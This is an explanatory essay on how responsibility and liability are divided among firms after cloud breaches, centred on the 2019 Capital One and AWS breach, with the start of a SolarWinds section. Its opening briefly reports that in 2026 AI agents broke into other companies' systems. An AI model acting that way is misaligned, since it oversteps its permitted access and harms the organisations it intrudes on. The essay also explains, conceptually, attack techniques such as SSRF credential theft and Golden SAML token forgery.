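# How blame is divided among firms after cloud breaches, and what this means for AI agent incidents

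## How responsibility is divided when several firms run one system

After a cloud breach, companies, regulators and courts divide the blame among several parties. Some of this happens in press statements, some in contracts signed long before the incident, and some in lawsuits that may take years. The subject drew wide attention in 2019, after an intruder copied data that the US bank Capital One kept on Amazon's servers. It drew attention again in 2026, when AI agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools, accounts and other software) broke into other companies' systems. Such disputes are confusing partly because the law doesn't divide the cost of a failure the same way firms divide the work of running a system.

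### What the provider runs and what the customer configures

A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out the computing power, storage and software in them. When a hospital rents a virtual server, its staff still decide who may log in, which network connections the server accepts and whether outsiders can read its files. Providers publish statements of which security tasks are theirs and which are the customer's, and the industry calls such a statement a shared responsibility model.

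The *Shared Responsibility Model* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS looks after the buildings, hardware, network and the software that splits one physical machine into many virtual ones. The customer's duties depend on the product. With EC2, which rents out virtual servers, the customer must update the operating system, maintain any applications it installs and configure the firewall that AWS supplies. With the storage service S3, AWS also runs the operating system and platform, and the customer manages its data, encryption options and access permissions. Some tasks fall to both. AWS patches its infrastructure, the customer patches its own servers, and each trains its own staff.

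The US National Security Agency (NSA) sorts these arrangements into three types in *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024). Under infrastructure as a service, the customer rents bare computing resources and secures nearly everything it puts on them. Under platform as a service, the provider also maintains the operating system, and the customer secures the code it writes. Under software as a service, such as web email, the provider maintains the application as well, but the customer still controls accounts, access and data. The NSA warns that customers often believe the provider covers more than it does. Cloud platforms carry out a customer's instructions without anyone at the provider checking them, so a hospital can mistakenly open a folder of patient records to the whole internet. The NSA also says the provider is not responsible for noticing when an intruder exploits the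 customer's mistake.

The shared responsibility model divides tasks between the cloud provider and its customer. If a hospital's files are breached, the model helps establish who was supposed to set the permissions on a folder. A finding of fault also depends on whether the hospital's staff took reasonable care, whether the provider shipped the service with a risky default setting or buried the warning, and whether the intruder would have got in anyway through a flaw in a third firm's billing program. The provider also wrote the model, and a court need not accept a firm's own description of its duties. AWS itself tells customers that their responsibilities depend partly on applicable laws and regulations. A breach can also happen only because the provider and the customer each neglected a task, and the model gives no way to weigh one lapse against the other.

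### The legal tools

Courts and contracts determine how much of the blame each firm bears. A firm is negligent when it fails to take reasonable care and the failure causes harm. One influential test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In the legal scholar Richard Posner's restatement (given in Harris 1992), a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. If a hospital faces a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 million breach, its expected loss is $1 million a year, so it would be negligent to skip a $200,000 precaution that removes the risk.

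Breach of contract is a failure to do what one promised, such as encrypting backups or reporting an intrusion within two days. The injured party usually has to prove the promise and the failure, but not carelessness. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal bills if a stated event occurs. It changes who pays without changing who was careless. A liability cap limits what one firm can recover from another, often to a multiple of the fees paid. A hospital that pays its provider $500,000 a year under a cap of twice the annual fees can recover at most $1 million, even if it lost $100 million. Caps often have exceptions, and firms have gone to court over them. Caps do not ordinarily bind people who never signed the contract, such as the hospital's patients.

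The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum saw terms of this kind as a general problem in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to her essay of that year and describes "ownership without liability" as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. Software companies keep the rights to their products and use the terms of service to deny responsibility for what the products do.

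When several firms are at fault for a single loss that can't be split into separate injuries, how much each must pay depends on the liability rule. Under several-only liability, each firm owes only its own share, while under joint and several liability, the injured party may collect the whole loss from any one of them. A firm that has paid more than its share then has a right of contribution, which lets it recover the excess from the others. The law firm Kennedys warns in its article on the US rules, *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, that many defendants wrongly expect to owe only their own percentage.

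The choice of rule matters most when a firm at fault cannot pay. Suppose a breach costs a hospital $100 million, and a court finds a software supplier 50 percent at fault, a cloud provider 30 percent and an IT contractor 20 percent. The supplier is insolvent and pays nothing. Under several-only liability, the hospital collects $30 million from the provider and $20 million from the contractor, and bears the other $50 million itself. Under joint and several liability, it collects the full $100 million from the two solvent firms. They split the supplier's share three to two, in proportion to their own fault, so the provider pays $60 million in total and the contractor $40 million. The hospital could also collect all $100 million from the contractor, which would then have to pursue the provider for $60 million. The table shows what each party finally bears, in millions of dollars, in this case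 and in the milder case where the contractor is the insolvent firm.

| Insolvent firm | Rule | Supplier (50%) | Provider (30%) | Contractor (20%) | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Several only | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Supplier | Joint and several | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Contractor | Several only | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Contractor | Joint and several | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |

When a liable party is bankrupt or defunct, lawyers call its share of the liability an orphan share. Kilbert (2011), in *Neither Joint nor Several*, ranks the question of who pays it among the most controversial in lawsuits between private parties over the cleanup of polluted land. Those cases, like cloud breaches, can involve many contributors and firms that no longer exist. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Joint and Several Liability* cites one argument for joint and several liability from the commentator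 David Debenham, who points out that the injured party often cannot know who contributed to its loss, while the defendants can. That argument has force after a cloud breach because the provider and the suppliers hold the logs. *Joint and Several Liability* by NAMIC, a US insurers' trade body, calls the rule unfair and irrational because a firm with minimal fault can end up paying the entire judgment. A large cloud provider has reason to worry about this, because it will often be the richest party in the chain, whatever its share of the fault.

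American law has not settled on one answer. The American Law Institute (2000), a body of lawyers, judges and scholars, set out alternative rules in its restatement, including hybrids that depend on whether a defendant's share of responsibility passes a threshold. In Texas, according to *Chapter 18-4 Joint and Several Liability*, a defendant ordinarily owes the whole amount only if the jury assigns it more than 50 percent of the responsibility. No firm in the hospital example exceeds 50 percent, so the hospital would bear the $50 million. In New Hampshire, a defendant below 50 percent normally pays only its own share, but *Sidestepping the Repeal of Joint and Several Liability* argues that a separate clause still reallocates the share that an insolvent defendant cannot pay. On that reading, the hospital would recover in full.

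The division of the loss changes again if the injured firm was also careless, as cloud customers often are. Suppose the hospital, rather than the contractor, was 20 percent at fault. Under several-only liability, it recovers $30 million from the provider and bears $70 million. If the provider is jointly liable for everything except the hospital's own share, the provider pays $80 million and the hospital bears $20 million. Zavos, writing about California, argues for a middle course in which all remaining parties, including the injured one, absorb the orphan share in proportion to their fault. The provider would then pay $60 million and the hospital would bear $40 million. Depending on the rule, the same conduct and findings of fault leave the hospital with a loss of between $20 million and $70 million.

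### The cheapest cost avoider

Those rules divide a loss that has already happened. In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi examined how the division affects the number of future accidents. The book's best-known idea is the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. If that party bears the loss, it has both a reason and the means to prevent the next one. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, considers Calabresi's book the most important on the law of civil wrongs in fifty years.

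Suppose a cloud service with 1,000 customers has a flaw with an expected loss of $20 million, or $20,000 per customer. The provider can remove the flaw for $2 million, or each customer can guard against it separately for $50,000, a total of $50 million. Either method avoids the expected loss. The provider is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, and its repair leaves the provider and its customers $18 million better off in total.

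Suppose the customers alone bear the loss. Each would have to spend $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of $20,000, so a sensible customer does nothing, and under Hand's test it is not negligent. The provider owes nothing, so it has no reason to spend $2 million fixing the flaw, and the customers keep bearing a combined expected loss of $20 million, ten times the cost of the fix. If the provider bears the loss instead, it spends $2 million to avoid losing $20 million. Even if it passes the whole cost on, each customer pays $2,000 more and is $18,000 better off. But if liability caps reduce the provider's expected payout below $2 million, leaving the flaw in place again costs it less than fixing it.

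The customers could also pay for the repair. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the efficient outcome no matter who the law initially made bear the loss. Here, any total payment between $2 million and $20 million leaves both sides better off. At the low end, each customer pays $2,000 to save $20,000.

Getting 1,000 customer firms to share the cost of a repair is difficult. Smith's *Property and Property Rules* lists the obstacles as transaction costs, holding out and free riding. The repair protects every customer, including those that paid nothing, so each would rather let the others pay. Contributors still gain if only 500 firms pay $4,000 each, but not if only 100 pay $20,000 each. A customer that expects most of the others not to contribute will therefore not contribute either. Smith summarises a general lesson from Calabresi and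 Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), which is that when such obstacles block a worthwhile bargain, a duty to pay damages afterwards works better than a rule that requires the parties to agree first.

The provider could avoid the collective negotiation by making the repair and adding $2,000 to each customer's bill. This would be profitable only if customers believed that the flaw existed and that the repair worked. But they usually cannot test the underlying infrastructure, as the NSA notes, so a rival that skipped the repair could charge less and look just as safe.

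The provider is not always the right target. If the weak point is a password that a hospital employee used on several websites, the hospital can deal with it more cheaply, at least until the provider makes a second login step the default. Applying the idea also requires figures that outsiders rarely have, and it does not establish who was at fault, since a customer may have made a careless error that the provider could have made harmless far more cheaply.

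### Many hands and the avoidance of blame

Even with perfect legal rules, someone has to establish who did what, which is hard when many people contributed. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this as the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996, and Cooper and colleagues summarize her analysis as showing that it arises at four levels. No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a program; separate groups write its parts, some of them at other firms; the finished program depends on other programs; and a fault may lie in the hardware or in how it interacts with the software. A cloud breach can involve all four levels, spread across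 several companies. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing harm through pre-trained AI components as a technical problem that engineers can address.

Another of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability, the computer as scapegoat, is especially relevant to AI agents. When people find that a computer was involved in an incident, they tend to stop looking for the humans responsible. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which played a part in the death, rather than on the person who fired it.

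When many people share the work, it is hard to tell who is at fault, and the people involved may prefer it that way. *The Blame Game*, a study of government by the political scientist Christopher Hood, distinguishes three ways of avoiding blame. According to Boerbaitz's review of the book, officials can manage the story through spin or silence, arrange formal responsibilities so that blame lands elsewhere, or adopt procedures that give them a defence. All three have counterparts in business: the carefully worded breach notice, the contract that gives a risky task to the customer, and the security checklist that a firm can later show to a court. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) also distinguish between avoiding blame in anticipation and reacting to it once it comes. A shared responsibility model can help a firm avoid blame in anticipation, even if it was written to help customers.

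Motives are hard to prove, as Boerbaitz objects, and the same measure can protect both the organisation and the public. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk Regulation Under Pressure*, give an example from one of the six areas of British risk regulation they studied. After a 1997 law required police to register child sex offenders, the agencies that managed released offenders began sharing information and working together. This improved their handling of the risk but also spread responsibility so widely that no single agency would carry the blame for a tragedy. Hood and Rothstein also note that institutions limit openness to limit liability, in keeping with the standard advice of lawyers and insurers never to admit fault. Companies hear the same advice after a breach, and when they follow it, other firms don't get the details they would need to protect themselves.

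### Accountability and learning

In *Public Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens calls accountability a "hurrah-word" that nobody can be against. He therefore proposed a narrow definition, which Cooper and colleagues adopt, under which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the people harmed, and may face sanctions. Learning, by contrast, means that someone publishes a finding, or changes a product, default setting or practice, in a way that makes a similar incident less likely. A provider can pay a large settlement without fixing the flaw, or fix it quietly without paying anyone or explaining anything.

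Scholars disagree about how much assigning blame hinders the search for the truth. Kuipers and Brändström's *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises* reviews research suggesting that blame games do not always help an inquiry find the truth. Accident investigators face a continuous tension, because even a report written purely to prevent the next accident leaves someone accused. Any human error it identifies may also encourage a lawsuit, so witnesses who know this have reason to say less.

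Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, takes nearly the opposite view, criticising the US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, for declining to judge individuals. The commission blamed a "failure of imagination", which left reformers unsure which offices to redesign. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which involved several companies, also avoided apportioning blame, but it traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes. On this view, an inquiry has to establish who did what even if nobody intends to punish them. Thompson would then appoint named overseers for the repaired organisation, so that someone answers for the next failure.

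The two positions are closer than they seem. Investigators need a detailed account of each party's actions, but the threat of liability gives each party a reason to withhold it. A lawsuit can bring those details out or keep them hidden, and Hood argues that blaming sometimes helps establish who was responsible. Which effect is stronger depends on the evidence in each case, which can be organised under four questions.

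1. Who had control? This covers the systems, settings and credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program in) that each firm could have changed before the breach, and at what cost.
2. Who was blamed? The answer may differ between the press, the regulator and the court.
3. Who paid? What counts is the final burden, after caps, indemnities, contribution and insolvency.
4. What changed? Published findings count, and so do altered products, defaults and practices, at the firm that suffered the breach or at any other. A promise to do better does not count until one of these follows.

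## Capital One and Amazon Web Services after the 2019 breach

On July 29, 2019, Capital One announced that an intruder had copied personal data from storage the bank rented from AWS. CIO Dive put the number of people affected at about 106 million, roughly six million of them in Canada. Most of the data came from credit card applications that consumers and businesses submitted between 2005 and early 2019. It included names, addresses, birth dates, self-reported incomes and credit scores. For about 200,000 Americans, it also included Social Security numbers or linked bank account numbers. The FBI arrested Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, and within days politicians were asking whether AWS shared the blame with the bank.

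### The route to the data

The theft depended on four conditions, three under Capital One's control and one under AWS's. Capital One had misconfigured a web application firewall, a program that screens traffic to a website, which it ran on a virtual server in AWS's cloud. An outsider could send the firewall a web address and get back the content at that address. This technique, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), is dangerous because a company's server can reach internal addresses that the public cannot.

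One of those addresses led to AWS's metadata service. A program on a rented server often needs to read files in S3, and keeping a permanent password on the server would be risky, so AWS gives each server an internal address where programs can collect temporary credentials. In 2019, the service supplied them in reply to any ordinary web request from the server. It could not distinguish a program that needed the credentials from a firewall relaying a stranger's request.

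The credentials had the permissions of a role that Capital One had assigned to the firewall's server. That role could read the applicants' files, although a firewall has no obvious need to. Paige Thompson could use the credentials to access the bank's cloud storage directly and copy the files to her own computer.

| Condition | Firm in control | Change that would have blocked this route |
|---|---|---|
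| The firewall had the wrong settings | Capital One | Correct the settings |
| The firewall's server fetched internal addresses for an outsider | Capital One | Refuse requests for internal addresses |
| The metadata service supplied credentials without a further check | AWS | Require something that a relayed request lacks |
| The role could read applicants' files | Capital One | Limit the role to what the firewall needed |

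Under the shared responsibility model, the customer is clearly responsible for the firewall settings and the role. The model is less useful for assigning blame for the third condition, the metadata service. The service worked as AWS had designed it, so AWS had not neglected any of its responsibilities under the model, but the design made a customer's mistake much more damaging.

Capital One also failed to notice the theft, and learned of it only because Paige Thompson sent messages about it to Kat Valentine, a security professional, who reported it. According to Threatpost, a security news site, the intruder had access to the data between March 19 and July 17, 2019. AWS pointed out that it sells tools for spotting such intrusions.

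Capital One was one of many victims. The fullest public account of the hacking is in the Ninth Circuit appeals court's 2025 ruling on the sentence, *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson*. Thompson used a script to scan millions of public internet addresses associated with AWS for weaknesses. She obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30. She also used victims' accounts to rent servers that mined cryptocurrency for her at the victims' expense. She had left Amazon more than two years before the hacking began, and the method the court describes did not require an employee's access.

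### The senators and Amazon

A week after the announcement, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos. GeekWire reported that he asked whether the intruder had used SSRF, how many AWS customers had suffered such attacks in the previous two years, and what Amazon had done to teach customers about the danger. He also noted that Ford, Michigan State University, Ohio's transport department and an Italian bank were looking into possibly related intrusions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democratic senator seeks answers from Amazon on Capital One data breach* (2019). His main argument, quoted by Compliance Alliance, was that if several organisations made similar configuration errors, it was time to ask whether the technology's maker "shares responsibility for the breaches."

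Stephen Schmidt, then the chief information security officer of AWS, replied the same month. He attributed the breach to Capital One's misconfigured firewall and said that AWS gave customers clear guidance on protecting themselves from SSRF, according to American Banker. He also acknowledged that the intruder had exploited an SSRF weakness. He promised that AWS would scan customers' settings for similar errors and would "err on the side of over-communication." Wyden had asked about other victims, and AWS said it knew of no breaches at other "noteworthy" customers, though there might have been small numbers that nobody had reported to it.

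Later events weakened that last answer. Later in August, a grand jury indicted Paige Thompson for breaching servers with data from about 30 other companies, and the eventual count of 200 organisations supports Wyden's point about repeated errors. AWS may have been telling the truth about what it knew in early August, since a provider can't always tell that a customer's credentials have been stolen. But if AWS couldn't see the pattern, it had little basis for suggesting that the problem was confined to one bank.

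In late October, Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate. In a press release from Wyden's office, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, the senators said that Amazon "knew, or should have known" that AWS was vulnerable and called its cloud services defective. Nextgov's *Senators Push FTC to Investigate Amazon's Role in Capital One Hack* summarises their evidence. A researcher had given a prominent public demonstration of the weakness in 2014. Google and Microsoft had built protections into their clouds, in 2013 and 2017 according to Threatpost. In August 2018, an outside security expert had emailed Amazon's security team to recommend defences like those of its competitors.

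The email is the most specific of the three. Amazon replied that it would look into the issue, but the senators wrote that it then failed to act and never explained why. The exchange shows that Amazon received a warning almost a year before Capital One's announcement, along with a proposed remedy that two large competitors already used. A negligence case under Hand's test would also need evidence of how likely Amazon thought an attack was and what it expected a remedy to cost, which the exchange doesn't provide.

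Amazon called the senators' claim "baseless" and a publicity attempt by "opportunistic politicians". It said the intruder had attacked Capital One's firewall and that SSRF was only one of the steps that followed. CyberScoop's *Sens. Warren, Wyden want to know if Amazon shares some blame* also quotes Amazon's claim that the intruder could have used a number of other methods instead of SSRF, "given the level of access already gained".

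Capital One did not join the criticism of AWS. It said that the vulnerability was "not specific to the cloud" and that the same elements existed in companies' own data centres. The bank had commercial reasons to say this. It was one of the few large financial firms that relied on AWS, it had presented the move as modernisation, and it closed its last data centres the following year. Calling AWS unsafe would have invited questions about the bank's decision to use it.

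### Testing the causal arguments

Security specialists disagreed about the senators' letter. Chris Morales of the security company Vectra told Threatpost that blaming Amazon was like blaming the owner of an apartment complex when someone robs a tenant. The comparison works for the firewall, which Capital One was responsible for securing. It works less well for the metadata service, which Amazon designed and customers could not redesign. Amazon also kept supplying that service to customers after a warning that a known technique could exploit it.

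Balaji Parimi of CloudKnox Security put the responsibility "squarely" on the customer, who decides which roles have which privileges. He noted that AWS and other clouds offer tens of thousands of configurations and privileges, and that a single role with too many privileges was enough to cause this breach. This is good evidence that Capital One could have prevented the breach, but it also supports the case for holding AWS responsible too. If one error among tens of thousands of settings can expose 100 million people, some customers are bound to make it, and the provider has a stronger reason to limit the damage.

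Evan Johnson, who managed a product security team at the internet company Cloudflare, had argued in August that AWS's product was "not complete" because SSRF kept affecting its biggest customers. He suggested that AWS make the metadata service refuse any request without a special header (an extra line of information attached to a web request). An attacker who can choose only which address a server fetches usually cannot add one. He also suggested making temporary credentials work only from the customer's own private network, which would have made credentials copied to a stranger's computer useless.

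Amazon's claim that other methods would have worked as well depends on what access the intruder had. If she could run her own commands on the firewall's server, she could have sent a request with any header she liked, and a header check would not have stopped her. If she could only make the firewall fetch addresses, the check would probably have stopped her at that point, unless the firewall also forwarded headers that she supplied. Amazon's statement referred to her level of access but didn't name any other methods, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

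The other victims weaken Amazon's claim. Amazon was describing what a determined intruder could have done inside one bank, but Paige Thompson was running a script across millions of addresses and collecting credentials wherever it succeeded. A check that she could have bypassed at Capital One with some effort might still have spared many of the other organisations, because she would have had to repeat that effort for each one.

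These figures also support Amazon's emphasis on permissions. According to the Ninth Circuit, the attacker downloaded data "if the credentials permitted". She had credentials from at least 200 organisations and data from at least 30, so tight permissions may have protected many of the rest, though some may have had nothing she wanted.

The two sides' causal arguments are compatible. Capital One's errors exposed the bank, and the lack of a check in the metadata service let the attacker use the faulty firewall to obtain credentials. Because Amazon could add a check once for all its customers, it was a plausible cheapest cost avoider for that part of the breach. Requiring the check would still have imposed nontrivial costs, because many customers' programs collected credentials the old way and would have stopped working until someone rewrote them.

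### Penalty, lawsuit and settlement

In August 2020, Capital One received the first large penalty, an $80 million fine from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC faulted the bank for moving major systems to the cloud without first establishing an effective way to assess the risks. Thomson, a journalist at *The Register*, describes it as a fine for poor data security. The OCC's case concerned the bank's management of its own risks, and Amazon paid none of the penalty.

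The FTC could have considered Amazon's role directly. Under US law, a business practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Card applicants had no way to avoid the injury, although Capital One could have done so by correcting its firewall. A case against Amazon might therefore have depended on whose ability to avoid the injury counted. The FTC declined to comment on the senators' request and does not appear to have brought a public case against Amazon over the breach. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so this doesn't show whether the agency investigated.

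Private plaintiffs got further. Their lawyers, Webster, Siegel, Riebel and colleagues (2022), recount the case in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval*. People affected by the breach filed more than 60 lawsuits against the two companies, and a judicial panel sent the cases to a single federal court in Virginia. The main complaint accused both companies of negligence, breach of contract and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else), and of violating state consumer laws. In April 2020, both companies asked the judge to dismiss all the claims. They argued that the plaintiffs had not alleged a harm the law recognises, that the companies were not the legal cause of any harm, and that Virginia law imposed no general duty to safeguard personal information.

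On September 18, 2020, Judge Anthony Trenga rejected most of these arguments. Mealey's (2020), a legal news service, reported that claims of negligence, unjust enrichment and breach of contract went ahead in part or in full. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid claim. The ruling therefore meant that Amazon might owe something to people who had never been its customers, but it did not decide that Amazon had been careless. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can't Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack* (2020) went too far when it opened by stating that Amazon could not avoid liability.

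Capital One then asked the judge to reconsider the ruling on duty of care, and Amazon joined the request. Capital One argued that Virginia's negligence law had until then covered physical injuries, not economic losses like these, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court's Cloud Hack Ruling* (2020). The judge refused but later put the question to the Virginia Supreme Court, which declined to take it. Neither company had reason to blame the other at this point, because a ruling that no duty existed would have defeated the negligence claims against both.

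Amazon raised the issue again in July 2021, when it asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the ground that it owed the plaintiffs no duty of care. The plaintiffs replied that Amazon had taken on such a duty because it should have made sure its networks were secure and known about the threats to Capital One's data, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case* (2021). The judge heard a full day of argument in September but had not ruled when the parties settled, so no court decided whether a cloud provider owes a duty of care to its customer's customers, or whether the metadata service's design breached such a duty.

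Capital One agreed to pay $190 million to settle the case. Only the bank and the plaintiffs signed the initial terms. Both Capital One and AWS denied all liability, according to the court filing quoted by Insurance Journal (2021). Under the final agreement, the bank funds the whole settlement, and the plaintiffs also give up their claims against Amazon, which is an "intended third-party beneficiary" under the agreement.

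Several explanations fit this outcome. Capital One had promised in its privacy notice to safeguard customers' information, so the plaintiffs' contract claim against the bank was more direct than any claim they had against Amazon. The bank also had reason to want Amazon released, because if the plaintiffs had continued against Amazon alone and won, Amazon might have sought contribution from Capital One. Their cloud contract may also have included an indemnity. The plaintiffs' release does not cover claims between the companies, and a private payment could have changed the final split of the cost without appearing in the settlement.

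Each person whose data Paige Thompson took could claim up to $25,000 from the $190 million settlement for losses traceable to the breach, along with payment for time spent dealing with it. Everyone could also get at least three years of identity protection services. The settlement averaged about $1.94 per person. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for $63.3 million in fees and $2.3 million in expenses, which would reduce the average to about $1.27 before administration costs. Only four people submitted substantive objections, and one of them called the amount "absurdly low". The *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2022) overruled them in September 2022 and called the result outstanding given the risks of the case.

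Including the OCC's fine, Capital One's known payments reached $270 million, not counting its own legal and repair costs. Early reports had put the bank's expected cost at $100 million to $150 million, according to Finextra's *US lawmakers intensify questioning over Capital One data breach*. The bank also had to make security changes that the court could enforce for at least two years. The plaintiffs' lawyers say they used what they learned about the cause of the breach to negotiate these changes. The agreement imposed no similar commitments on Amazon.

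The lawsuit produced far more information than the public received. The companies handed over about 350,000 documents, and the plaintiffs questioned 46 company witnesses under oath. Stuart Madnick, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote an expert opinion on the root causes of the breach and how the companies should have prevented it. But the case never went to trial, where lawyers would have tested such evidence in public, and the parties had agreed to a protective order that restricts how the evidence can be used. Capital One tried to withhold thousands of documents under a privilege covering communications between banks and their supervisors, and the parties also fought over a report on the breach that Capital One had commissioned. In December 2020, a judge limited what Amazon had to produce and called some of the plaintiffs' requests "overbroad" (Arciga, 2020,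 *Amazon Needn't Supply Docs In Capital One Breach Suit*).

### The prosecution

The criminal case was about the intruder's conduct, and the weaknesses she used came up mostly as an excuse for it. In June 2022, a jury convicted Paige Thompson of wire fraud and six counts of computer fraud and abuse. Federal guidelines suggested 14 to 17.5 years in prison, and prosecutors asked for seven. Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced her to the about 100 days she had already spent in custody and five years of probation, three of them in home detention. He also ordered her to pay more than $40 million in restitution.

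In March 2025, the Ninth Circuit threw out Paige Thompson's sentence by two votes to one. The majority held that Judge Lasnik had given too much weight to her personal history, including trauma, autism and the risks she would face in prison as a transgender woman, and too little to the seriousness of the crime and the need to deter others. The dissenting judge thought the sentence was within Lasnik's discretion.

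Paige Thompson had blamed the companies' poor security for her thefts, and the majority treated this as a sign of malice. She also suggested that her crimes had done some good because the companies had since improved their defences. The majority answered that she could have reported the flaws without stealing data or using other people's computers.

Lasnik imposed essentially the same sentence again later that year, according to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*. He admitted he had explained his reasons poorly the first time, and noted that the hacker had not reoffended in three years under supervision. He also kept the $40.7 million restitution order. She is unlikely to pay much of it, since court documents predict she will live paycheck to paycheck until retirement.

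Her lack of money also matters to the companies. In a state with several-only liability that counts an intruder among the parties at fault, if a jury blamed her for 80 percent of a loss, the victims would have little hope of collecting that portion. Companies would then have good reason to emphasise her guilt, even if they could have stopped her cheaply with their own precautions.

### The change to Amazon's credential service

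On November 19, 2019, about four weeks after the senators wrote to the FTC, AWS released a second version of the metadata service. This version required a program to make two requests, first for a temporary token and then for credentials, with the token included in a header. The token request had to be of a type that most SSRF attacks cannot produce. The service also refused to issue a token if the request carried a header that many relaying programs add automatically, which covered some cases where a firewall might forward whatever an outsider sent. By default, the reply containing the token could not travel beyond the server.

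The change addressed only the third condition in the chain. A customer could still misconfigure a firewall or give a role too many permissions, but a typical relayed request would no longer return credentials. An intruder who could run programs on the server could still get them, as Amazon had argued about the original attack.

However, AWS left the old version running, which avoided breaking existing software but put the burden back on customers. To get the protection, they had to move their programs to the new version and then switch off the old one, which an attacker could otherwise still use. A company that has overlooked a faulty firewall may well overlook an optional setting too. AWS began making the new version the default only in 2023 and 2024, first for some servers that customers launched through its website and then for newly released types of server. Existing servers kept their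 old settings unless the customer changed them.

AWS had probably begun work on the new system before the senators' October letter. It had to design the system and update the software tools that customers' programs use to collect credentials, which would be hard to do in four weeks. The work could have started after Wyden's first letter in August, after the breach itself, or after the warning in 2018.

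The case for some influence is stronger. Amazon had not released a protection by July 2019, despite the public demonstration, its competitors' protections and the 2018 email. It released one less than four months after Capital One's announcement, and that protection required a header, as Johnson had proposed in August. A very public breach and the criticism that followed probably made the work more urgent. But Google already used a header, which made it the obvious solution, so the resemblance does not show that Amazon took the idea from its critics. Only Amazon's internal records could separate the breach's effect from the senators', or show whether the project was already under way.

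Amazon's denials are weak evidence on this question, because a company facing dozens of lawsuits has reason to deny fault even if its engineers are working on a fix. US evidence rules give it some freedom to do both, since plaintiffs generally cannot use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective or its maker negligent. The rule exists so that companies will not leave a hazard in place for fear that fixing it will be taken as an admission of fault. Amazon could therefore call the criticism baseless in October and release the protection in November without giving the plaintiffs such an admission.

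## SolarWinds, Microsoft and the hacked customers, 2020 to 2025

Capital One's own mistake let Paige Thompson reach its data, but most victims of the attack discovered in December 2020 let the intruders in by following standard security advice to install software updates promptly. SolarWinds, a company in Austin, Texas, sells Orion, a program that IT departments use to monitor their networks. In 2020 it sent customers Orion updates that intruders had inserted malicious code into. A Senate committee report quoted in beSpacific's *Federal Cybersecurity* (2021) attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

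### From 18,000 downloads to about 100 victims

The intruders tampered with SolarWinds' build process, the automated step that turns source code into the product customers install. They left the source code itself unchanged, so a programmer rereading it would have found nothing wrong. Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company FireEye, described the method at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). The intruders tested the method with harmless code in October 2019. The malicious code went out in updates released between March and June 2020. It waited 11 days after installation before contacting the intruders, so that nobody would link the contact to the update. It also looked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down.

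Nearly 18,000 customers downloaded the code, but the intruders followed up on very few of them. Mandia compared the download to cracking open a window, and the second stage to climbing in to rob the house. The campaign affected about 100 private companies and at least nine federal agencies, according to opening statements in *Weathering the Storm* (2021), a hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Homeland Security. That is about 0.6 percent of the downloads, and even this overstates how often the update led to a break-in, because nearly a third of the victims had never used SolarWinds software, according to a federal official quoted by ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation. Mandia said that, apart from the update, the intruders most often got in by trying passwords, some of them exposed in earlier breaches elsewhere.

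Once inside, the intruders targeted the systems that control who can log in. Many organisations ran a Microsoft product called Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) on their own servers. An employee logs in once, and AD FS issues a digitally signed statement, in a format called SAML, that serves as proof of identity for cloud services such as Microsoft's email. These services accept any statement with a valid signature, so an intruder who copies the signing key from the AD FS server can forge statements and log in as anyone, including an administrator. A second login step, such as a code sent by text message, does not prevent this, because the cloud service treats the forged statement as proof that the login has already succeeded. Security researchers call this technique Golden SAML.

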